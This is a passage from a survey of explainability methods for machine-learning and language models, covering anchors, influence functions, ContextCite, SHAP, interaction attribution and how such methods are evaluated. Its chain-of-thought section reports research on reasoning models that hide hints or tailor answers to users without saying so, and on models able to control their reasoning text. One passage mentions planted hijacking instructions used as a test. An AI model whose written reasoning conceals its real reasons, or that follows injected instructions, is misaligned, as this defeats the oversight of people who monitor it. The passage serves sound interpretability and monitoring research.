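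The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each step. It estimates each candidate's precision by sampling, and draws more samples where the best candidates are hard to tell apart. Like LIME, it needs only the model's outputs. In the original paper, each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute. The resulting rule can fail for up to 5% of altered inputs, and there is a chance of up to 5% that it fails for more.

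Precision also depends on how the method draws the altered inputs. Suppose that 80% of a lender's applicants have a missed payment, 80% have high debt and 90% have a short history, all independently. Among applicants with a short history, 96% have at least one of the other problems, so the model refuses 96% of them. "Short history" therefore qualifies as an anchor for the refusal. It also covers 90% of applicants, while "missed payment", which has a precision of 100%, covers only 80%. An exact method would never choose "short history", because a short history doesn't guarantee a refusal. The anchor is a true statement about this population, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the cause of the refusal.

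For nine models, three on each of three datasets, the average precision of anchors on new cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%. It fell below the target for two of the models. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%, so a single anchor usually describes only a small part of a model's behaviour. In one example, a system answered questions about a photograph of a dog. When the question was which animal the photograph showed, the anchor revealed that the word "What" was enough to produce the answer "dog". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor was in the picture.

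Anchors are least useful when the model is nearly undecided. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and marital status. This explanation is faithful, because almost any change would have altered the prediction, but it shows little except that his case was close. Sufficient reasons of any kind can also omit changes a person would need to make. The refused loan applicant could learn that her missed payment was enough for the refusal without learning that she would also have to reduce her debt.

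### Tracing a prediction to its training examples

The direct way to find out which training examples affected a prediction is to remove one, retrain the model and compare the predictions, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

Training minimises a loss, a measure of how badly the model's outputs fit the known answers. If we remove training example z from a set of n examples, the loss on the case we want to explain changes by approximately

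(1/n) · ∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example with respect to the model's parameters. It measures how strongly the example pulls on each parameter. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient and little influence.
- H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that records how steeply the average loss rises when the parameters move in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull into a movement, which is large in directions where the other examples offer little resistance.
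- ∇L(z_test) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the case we are explaining.
- 1/n is the weight of a single example in training.

A positive result means removing the example would increase the loss, so the example helped. When the true answer for a case is unknown, we can measure the loss against the model's own prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) does this for language classifiers, so a positive score in that paper means the model would be less confident in its prediction without the example.

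We can check the formula on a simple model that predicts the same risk for everyone by averaging past outcomes. If four of ten past borrowers defaulted, the prediction is 0.4. With squared error as the loss, the formula estimates that removing one defaulter would lower the prediction by 0.06, to 0.34. The true new average is 3/9, or about 0.33. Adding up the estimated changes for all four defaulters gives a prediction of 0.16, but the true average without them is 0. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) add a correction for groups in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. This correction brought the estimates closer to the true values for linear models.

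Koh and Liang tested their estimates of the effect of removing a single training example by retraining the model without it. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on images of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential examples. They also used the method to find a fault they had created. From the training data of a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital, they removed 20 children, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test data. For one such child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training example. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child.

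### Where influence estimates break down

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Deep networks generally don't have such a loss, and training often stops before it reaches a minimum. In some directions the loss may be flat or curve downwards, and then H⁻¹ may not exist or may give meaningless results. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Damping of 0.01 reduces the estimated movement to an eleventh of its size in a direction with a curvature of 0.001, but makes almost no difference in a direction with a curvature of 1. Damping can therefore change which examples appear most influential.

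Koh and Liang tried damping on a small convolutional network whose training had not converged. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and after removing each example they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. Training a deep network from a new random start can change its predictions even when the data stay the same, so the effect of one example may be hard to separate from chance.

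Larger networks also make H too big to compute, since a model with a million parameters would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of H⁻¹ and ∇L(z_test) without building H, and reuse the result for every training example. Methods for language models with billions of parameters simplify further. Some treat each layer's part of H separately, some compress the gradients before comparing them, and others leave out H and add up how well the gradients of two examples agree at several points during training. Retraining such a model once for every example would take too much computation, so most of the direct evidence for these methods comes from smaller models. Data attribution also gets little attention, making up only 2% of the explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed.

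An influence estimate is faithful if it matches what retraining would do, so it explains how the model came about. Two lenders could train identical loan models on different records, and the applicant's most influential examples would then differ even though every score was the same. This kind of explanation suits a developer looking for mislabelled or missing data. For the applicant, even a perfect estimate would only identify other borrowers whose records raised her score, and she can't change those records or learn from them which of her own problems mattered.

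## Explaining the output of language models

The loan model returns one score, but a language model returns text, which it writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To apply the earlier methods to this text, researchers have to decide which parts of the input count as features and which number represents the output.

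### Choosing the features and the score

Tokens are the smallest possible features, but many are only fragments of words, which mean little to a reader, and a long document contains thousands of them. Researchers therefore often use words, sentences or whole retrieved documents as features instead. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, and treated each word and each video frame as one feature. Even so, estimating Shapley values took so long that they used only 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets. With very few features, Shapley values can be computed exactly, without sampling. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) treats five components of an AI agent's instructions as features and computes their values from all 32 combinations.

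For a multiple-choice question, the score can be the model's raw score, or logit, for the letter it chose. For free text, the usual score is the log-probability of the response the model has already given:

log p(R | C, Q) = Σ log p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where C is the context, such as a news article, Q is the question and r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the response R. Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.36, and its logarithm is −1.02. If removing a sentence from the article lowers the middle probability to 0.1, the log-probability falls to −2.63. To explain one statement within a longer response, we add up only that statement's tokens and leave the text before it in place.

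When we remove a sentence from the input, we measure how likely the model's original response has become instead of generating a new one. The sentence can therefore appear to matter even if removing it would change only the wording of the model's answer, because the original wording becomes less likely.

### ContextCite step by step

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted surrogate fitting to find which parts of a context led a model to make a statement. Their method works as follows:

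1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make altered contexts by keeping or deleting each sentence at random, with equal chances.
3. For each altered context, compute the probability p of the original statement and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, but the converted values can be any number, which suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model to these values. Each sentence's weight is its attribution.

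The fit minimises

Σ (y − b − Σ wᵢvᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|,

where y is the converted probability, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, wᵢ is its weight and b is a starting value. The last term is the Lasso penalty, which LIME also uses to drop weak features. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 altered contexts were enough to fit the surrogate. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 observations, but the Lasso can find a good solution if only a few sentences matter. In this case, two did. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to individual tokens.

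A linear surrogate has the same problem with repeated information as with the loan applicant's missed payment and debt. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the model's answer has a probability of 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting either sentence alone doesn't change the probability, which suggests that neither matters. Without the Lasso penalty, ContextCite's regression gives both the same positive weight, which is more useful. But the surrogate predicts probabilities of 0.96 with both sentences, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with none, when the true values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

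Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the weights by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the log-probability fell, and by checking whether the weights correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With 32 altered contexts per statement, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and one-at-a-time deletion. Attention weights did almost as well on the model Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Both tests delete sentences, as ContextCite does to obtain its weights, so they favour methods built on deletion. A more independent test used contexts containing a planted instruction to hijack the response. When the attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

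A high weight in ContextCite means that a sentence led the model to make the statement, whether or not the sentence supports it. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, ContextCite should point to the misread sentence. A conventional citation tool might find nothing, because it looks for text that supports the claim.

Models that classify text return one score per class, so the older attribution methods apply directly. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of these methods on a classifier of film reviews. SHAP agreed best with the words people had marked as important, while Integrated Gradients gave the most concise explanations. The paper names DeepLIFT as the most faithful overall, but in its results plain gradients came first on two of the four faithfulness measures, and LIME and DeepLIFT came first on one each.

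### Interactions between parts

Some effects come from a combination of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails", but the positive meaning comes from the two words together, so the classifier judges the sentence negative if "never" is masked.

An interaction score measures what a group of features adds beyond its members' separate effects. For a pair i and j, with no other features present, it is

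v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅).

For the missed payment and the debt in the loan model, this difference is 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5. The complete explanation of the applicant's score is 0.5 for the missed payment, 0.5 for the debt, 0.2 for the short history and −0.5 for having both a missed payment and debt. These four numbers add up to the gap of 0.7. They also reproduce the scores of all eight applicants, which no list of three numbers can do. Shapley interaction values average the same difference over different sets of other features. Here the average is also −0.5, because the difference is the same with or without a short history.

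Interactions are difficult to find because there are so many possible groups of features. A text with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and more than 79 million groups of up to five. Earlier methods that listed every group could handle only about 20 features. SPEX assumes that few interactions matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications, to choose which features to mask, so that it can identify the large interactions from a limited number of outputs. It can handle about 1,000 features. It predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods without interactions, but with 100 features it needs about 20,000 model calls for a single explanation.

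Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They observed that when a large group of words interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. Boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, learn this kind of pattern well. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the language model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from them. In two tasks, matching the accuracy of the full surrogate took about 200 interaction terms, which is few compared with the number of possible groups but still a lot for a person to read.

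ProxySPEX reports the trees' interactions, which may differ from the language model's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which can correct for this. It computes the trees' interactions exactly, then uses the same model calls to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and adds the two. In one example, it used 2,048 calls to explain how a model matched an image to a caption. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of Kernel SHAP to interactions.

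The correction works well for single features, but for groups of three or more it can add more noise than it removes. With n features and groups of up to k, its variance can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of calls. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For larger inputs, users usually have to rely on the trees alone. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also finds that most interactions in language models are close to zero, but notes that finding the interactions exactly takes exponential time in the worst case.

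### SHAP on internal features

Features can also come from inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these items features and usually label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the label describes when the feature is active but not how it affects the output.

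In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested whether SHAP could identify the features that affect the output. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7. They trained a probe, here a linear classifier that uses the autoencoder's features to predict whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. The probe was right 76% of the time. They then used SHAP to explain the probe.

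To check the SHAP values, they steered the language model by increasing one feature's activation and passing the altered activations through GPT-2. They then measured how much more likely "wonderful" became, relative to "awful", as the next word. They did this for 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. The table gives the rank correlations with the measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

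| Score given to each feature | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, averaged over sentences | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight in the probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP values tracked the size of the effects modestly, but didn't show whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". The probe's weights showed this better and require no further calculation.

Averaging may explain much of SHAP's failure to predict the direction of effects. As with any linear model, each SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between its activation and the background average. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged these values over 2,000 sentences from the same dataset as the background, so the differences should nearly cancel, leaving the sign of the average largely to chance. In a separate experiment, they removed features active in a given sentence. SHAP values for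 that sentence had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.31 for the averaged values. Local explanations were therefore better than the table suggests, but still weak.

The test also compares two different systems, because SHAP explained the probe while the steering changed GPT-2. A feature can help the probe predict sentiment even if GPT-2 does not use it, and SHAP would then be right about the probe. When the researchers replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed fairly well (0.42 to 0.80), but none reliably tracked the direction of the effects of steering. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task, and results from smaller samples of 20 features did not remain significant after statistical correction.

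### Written reasons and chains of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought can serve as an explanation of the answer. Unlike a self-explanation written afterwards, it can also help produce the answer, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test. First, the model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. Researchers test for this by adding a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, the model may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words don't reflect that computation. Changing or cutting parts of the reasoning can reveal whether the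 answer depends on its content. Third, the exact choice of words may carry hidden information, in which case rewording the text without changing its meaning should make the model perform worse.

Most published figures come from cue tests. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer, and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint when it changed the answer. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier work had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn of the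 hint.

These percentages depend on who or what judges the text. Young reports that three automatic classifiers, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The percentages also depend on the definition of acknowledgement, because a cue can appear in the reasoning without any statement that it affected the answer.

In August 2026, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, applied a stricter standard to 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Their cues revealed a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. They counted reasoning as faithful only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. The share of all cued answers that follow the preference without saying so is

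share that follow it × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the decision in 60% of those, the result is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Across the four types of cue, between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The rate was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between tools and user messages by at most 7 points. Tests that plant hints in questions may therefore overstate how faithful the reasoning is in agents that get most of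 their information from tools.

For the leading closed models, the evidence comes mainly from their developers. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026 and found that none had reported tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness. Anthropic's tests consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra could control what it writes in its reasoning much better than its predecessors. A model would probably need such control to hide its reasons deliberately, though having it doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful.

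Other researchers ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. According to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), a 2023 study found that people were convinced by self-explanations that didn't help them predict the model's behaviour. More recent models do better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) had one model predict another's answer to a changed question, with and without seeing the other model's explanation of its original answer. Seeing the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models it corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But explanations could still be badly misleading, as when GPT-5.2 acted against its stated reasons in a driving dilemma after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

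Predicting behaviour is also a weaker standard for an explanation than describing the model's computation. Claude's explanation that it adds numbers by carrying the 1 lets a reader predict its answer to almost any sum, even though the network computes the answer differently.

### Training a model to be interpretable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that developers should build explanations into training instead of adding them later. The paper, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, defines a faithful attribution by two conditions:

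- Agreement: the attribution correctly predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input or an internal feature.
- Validity: the alteration is of a kind the model has met in training, so its response isn't a guess about unfamiliar input.

Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training guarantees neither condition. Gradients can fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. Probes and sparse autoencoders can fail on it because a network may contain information that does not affect its output. Chains of thought can fail on it because nothing in training makes the words match the computation. SHAP and similar methods can fail on validity because they replace words with values that never appeared in the model's training. Post-hoc methods therefore come without a guarantee,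 though they may still be right in some cases.

Their own model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters and learned to fill in hidden tokens. Hiding a token to measure its effect therefore creates a kind of input the model knows from training. Just before the output, the network also passes its internal state through a layer of labelled concepts. The score for each possible token y is then an exact sum,

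score(y) = Σ (contribution of each concept) + remainder,

where the remainder is whatever the concepts don't cover. A user can turn a concept up or down and know in advance how the sum will change. This differs from the small, fully readable models that Rudin recommends, because the layers that compute the concepts are still opaque.

To use this approach, the company had to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts and label over a trillion tokens of text with them. The concept layer makes up 4% of the model's parameters, a share that would fall below 1% in the largest models. In training runs that covered a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer caused a small loss of efficiency that did not grow with scale, while the company's measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to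 16 times as much computing power. These results suggest that interpretability need not reduce performance much at this size, but the leading models have far more than eight billion parameters.

The two conditions also leave some earlier problems unsolved. Steerling-8B's input attribution hides one token at a time, so if either of two words is enough for an output, like the loan applicant's missed payment and debt, both can score zero. A concept's label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The contribution from "sports" would be numerically correct, but a reader would misunderstand it. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output, but unlike influence functions, this doesn't estimate whether the output would have been different without those texts.

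## Why explanation methods are studied apart from any one dataset or application

The explanations built into Steerling-8B work only for that model. Most other explanation methods are meant for a broad class of models, and researchers usually publish them in papers that aren't about a particular use such as lending or medicine. This is partly for convenience, because developers often replace their models. It is also because an explanation method takes a function as its input, so a claim that the method is correct is a claim about functions, whatever data they were learned from.

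### One explainer for many models

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that developers should keep the explainer separate from the model so that they can use whatever model predicts best. Ribeiro et al. doubt, for example, that a readable model could accurately judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, because the vocabulary is too large for a short list of rules and words such as "not" change the meaning of other words.

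A separate explainer can also explain the same model differently to different people. A loan applicant may want one main reason for a refusal, while a developer looking for a fault may want the weight of every feature. People's tolerance for detail also varies widely. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which people found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

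The explanation also doesn't have to use the same features as the model. This matters for language classifiers, because even a simple model would be unreadable if its features were the long lists of numbers that stand for words. Ribeiro and colleagues explained two classifiers' predictions for the sentence "This is not bad." One classifier used single words and the other was a neural network that used numerical representations of whole sentences, but both explanations gave weights to the same four words.

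A common format for explanations makes it easier to compare two models or replace one with another. If a lender switches from a decision tree to a neural network, its staff can keep reading the same kind of explanation. But the new explanations may be less reliable, because a kernel width that suits the tree may not suit the network. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that a flexible model can use the same feature differently from case to case, so its local explanations may seem to contradict one another.

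Some general methods, such as Integrated Gradients and TreeSHAP, work only on certain kinds of model. They still count as general here because they do not depend on what the features stand for.

### What a paper on a general method contributes

Some papers contribute a definition, as Wachter and colleagues did when they defined a counterfactual as the solution to a minimisation problem. Others contribute an algorithm for computing something already defined, such as TreeSHAP. Some prove that a method has a certain property, for example that attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to the difference between two outputs. Many papers mainly offer a demonstration, as the SmoothGrad paper did with its cleaner heat maps.

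Datasets play a limited part in this research. The proof about Integrated Gradients holds for loans and photographs alike, and no dataset could make it more certain. Researchers can check an algorithm by running it on an invented function for which they can work out the correct output by hand. The loan model isn't based on any data, but it was enough to show that LIME's ranking depends on the kernel width. A single invented function can also refute a general claim. The alarm example refuted the claim that Shapley values give 0 to features that don't matter to a prediction.

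Success on one dataset is limited evidence that an explanation method is faithful, because the data don't record why a model made its predictions. Explanations that look sensible may only mean that the model is sensible. The result also covers only the few models that researchers tested, so the method could fail on others.

Other claims do need real data. Measuring how often a known failure occurs in practice requires trained models, and finding out whether explanations help people requires experiments with human participants. A lender that adopts a general method also has to make choices that no general paper can settle, such as which reference input suits its applicants.

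### The evidence for LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues supported LIME with six experiments, three run entirely on computers and three with people.

The most direct test of faithfulness used models that were already readable. The researchers trained decision trees and logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME's explanations were limited to ten words per review, and on average they included more than 90% of the words the model had used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which repeatedly removed the most influential word until the prediction changed, did much worse on decision trees because changing one word at a time often had no effect on a tree, just as removing only the loan applicant's missed payment leaves her score unchanged.

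This is good evidence that LIME can find the features a model uses, but the measure doesn't account for their weights. If LIME could name three features of the loan model, it would score 100% at any kernel width, even though the weight of the missed payment ranges from 0.009 to 0.25. Naming extra words that the model didn't use doesn't lower the score either. A readable model may also be easier to imitate than the black boxes people want explained. Logistic regression in particular is close to linear, like LIME's surrogate.

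The second experiment included black-box models, such as a forest of 1,000 decision trees. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing them all changed it. A simulated user tried to judge from the explanation alone whether each prediction was trustworthy. With LIME, this user checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed when the untrustworthy features in the explanation were removed. LIME gave the best results for every model and both datasets, which suggests that its surrogates can predict the effect of removing several words at once.

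However, the simulated users of two rival methods had to follow a cruder rule and reject any prediction whose explanation contained an untrustworthy feature. An explanation of ten randomly chosen features has about a 94% chance of containing at least one, so users shown such explanations would have rejected nearly every prediction.

In the third experiment, simulated users chose between two forests that did equally well on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. The data contained ten artificial features that were linked to the right answer everywhere except in the test data. LIME helped the users pick the better forest more often than the word-removal method did. But unlike real users, the simulated users recognised an artificial feature whenever an explanation listed one.

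#### Choosing and improving a classifier

For the first experiment with people, Ribeiro and colleagues used messages from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism. A classifier trained on these messages relied on words that had nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The researchers removed many such words by hand, trained a second classifier, and tested both classifiers on new web pages about the two subjects.

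| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test data | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the original test data would have chosen the wrong classifier. In each version of the experiment, 100 crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning saw both classifiers' explanations for six messages, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and they did best when LIME produced the explanations and a second algorithm picked a varied set of messages to explain.

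This shows that explanations can reveal a fault that test accuracy hides. It is weaker evidence that the explanations were faithful, because workers also did well with the word-removal method. Workers could also succeed by choosing the classifier whose words looked more relevant, since the researchers had made the better classifier by removing words that looked irrelevant.

In the next experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words for removal. Ten workers each produced a new classifier, five more people then worked on each of those, and a third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the workers had never seen or heard of. This is stronger evidence of usefulness because the researchers measured the benefit on outside data rather than relying on the workers' opinions. They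 didn't test whether workers could have done as well with a plain list of the classifier's common words.

#### Wolves and huskies

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. They chose photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

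The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, including two mistakes, one on a wolf without snow and one on a husky with snow. They said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
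|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students evidently learned something about the classifier from the explanations. But no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question again. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier, so the results don't rule out that explanations make people suspicious of every model, including good ones. The researchers note that the sample was small.

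### The evidence for SHAP

Lundberg and Lee relied mainly on their uniqueness theorem. The corrected theorem holds for every function, which no experiment could establish. But it gives a lender no reason to accept its conclusion unless the lender accepts its conditions.

The finding that Kernel SHAP needs fewer queries than older ways of estimating Shapley values came from small experiments on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three of 100. This supports the algorithm, but it can't show that Shapley values are the right thing to estimate.

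Another experiment asked people to divide credit for the output of a simple rule. In one version, 30 people learned that a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. They divided a score of 2 between the symptoms. The Shapley values are 1 and 1, because each symptom adds 5 when it comes first and subtracts 3 when it comes second, which averages to 1. In the other version, 52 people divided a $5 prize among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly, where only the highest score counted. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. People's most common answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

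The participants knew the whole rule, so they weren't just guessing what a model ought to do. But the experiment tested whether people find Shapley's way of sharing credit natural, not whether SHAP correctly describes a neural network, whose rule nobody knows.

The last experiment used a network that classifies handwritten digits. Lundberg and Lee removed up to 20% of an image's pixels, chosen according to each explanation, to make the network classify an 8 as a 3. Across 20 images, removing pixels was more effective when the explanation method came closer to Shapley values.

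LIME and SHAP therefore became standard methods based on different kinds of evidence. LIME's experiments show that its explanations can be useful and identify the right features in some cases, but its kernel has no theoretical justification. The theorem supports SHAP, but there was little direct evidence that people could use SHAP's explanations to find faults in a model.

### How researchers have tested their methods

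Many papers have had less evidence than either of these. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples in which the explanation looked right, and authors can choose the examples that look best. Quantitative tests appeared in 58% of the papers and studies with people in 22%. Only about a quarter of those studies, or roughly 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the subject.

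Nauta and colleagues explain that looking at examples is not enough, because when an explanation looks wrong, inspection can't show whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation. Quantitative tests don't necessarily solve this, since many of the papers that used them measured only one property, often agreement with what people already believed, which is a form of plausibility. Practice did improve over the period, as the share of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell.

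In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduced or modified a measure of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 kinds. Eight kinds came from a single publication each. The largest kind, with 119 publications, compares explanations with ones assumed to be correct. Some of these reference explanations come from artificial data, but others are people's opinions about what should matter, so comparisons with them measure plausibility.

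There are 41 kinds of measure for evaluating explanations, including 18 for faithfulness, but no standard for using them. Dembinsky and colleagues report that few measures come with a threshold for a good score and that researchers don't agree on when to use which. They didn't test the measures against one another, so a lender can't learn from their review which ones to trust. They recommend using several measures and comparing a method's scores with those of random explanations, which at least shows whether the method does better than chance.

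### Foundations first, or more methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before deciding what they should achieve. Their main evidence is their review of 617 conference papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024:

| What the papers claimed | Share |
|---|---|
| to propose a new method | 77% |
| to test faithfulness | 56% |
| to define their goal formally | 11% |
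| to include a study with people | 11% |

These figures are approximate. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and the researchers disagreed with three of the 25 answers they checked by hand. The model recorded what the papers claimed and didn't assess the quality of their tests. About half of the papers were mainly about models designed to be readable, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanations, so the 56% is not the share of post-hoc methods that researchers tested for faithfulness.

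The 11% and the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found come from reviews of different conferences, so the difference doesn't prove that studies with people have become rarer. When Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated their analysis on 2025 papers from a computer vision conference and a language conference, about 19% to 20% included such studies.

Their survey of 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, 24 of them in universities, suggests how this affects practice. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. When asked why they chose a method, 18 said it was easy to use or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 said it had rigorous research behind it. To check whether explanations were correct, 15 compared them with expert knowledge and 12 used a quantitative measure.

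Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also cite earlier work in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools they had misunderstood. So the survey shows that some users value these methods, but not that the explanations were right.

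Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to state an explanation's purpose, the properties it needs and an experiment that could prove it wrong, and then to test it on the task it is meant to help with. For example, they say LIME's neighbourhood setting lacks a stated meaning.

They also consider the case for continuing to build methods. Existing methods may be too flawed to be worth a theory, and quick experiments may help users sooner than years of work on definitions. Deep learning advanced through trial and error, long before anyone could explain why it worked. They reply that this worked for deep learning because anyone could see whether a model's predictions improved. Explanation research has no such clear measure of progress, so researchers can't use trial and error to decide which methods to keep.

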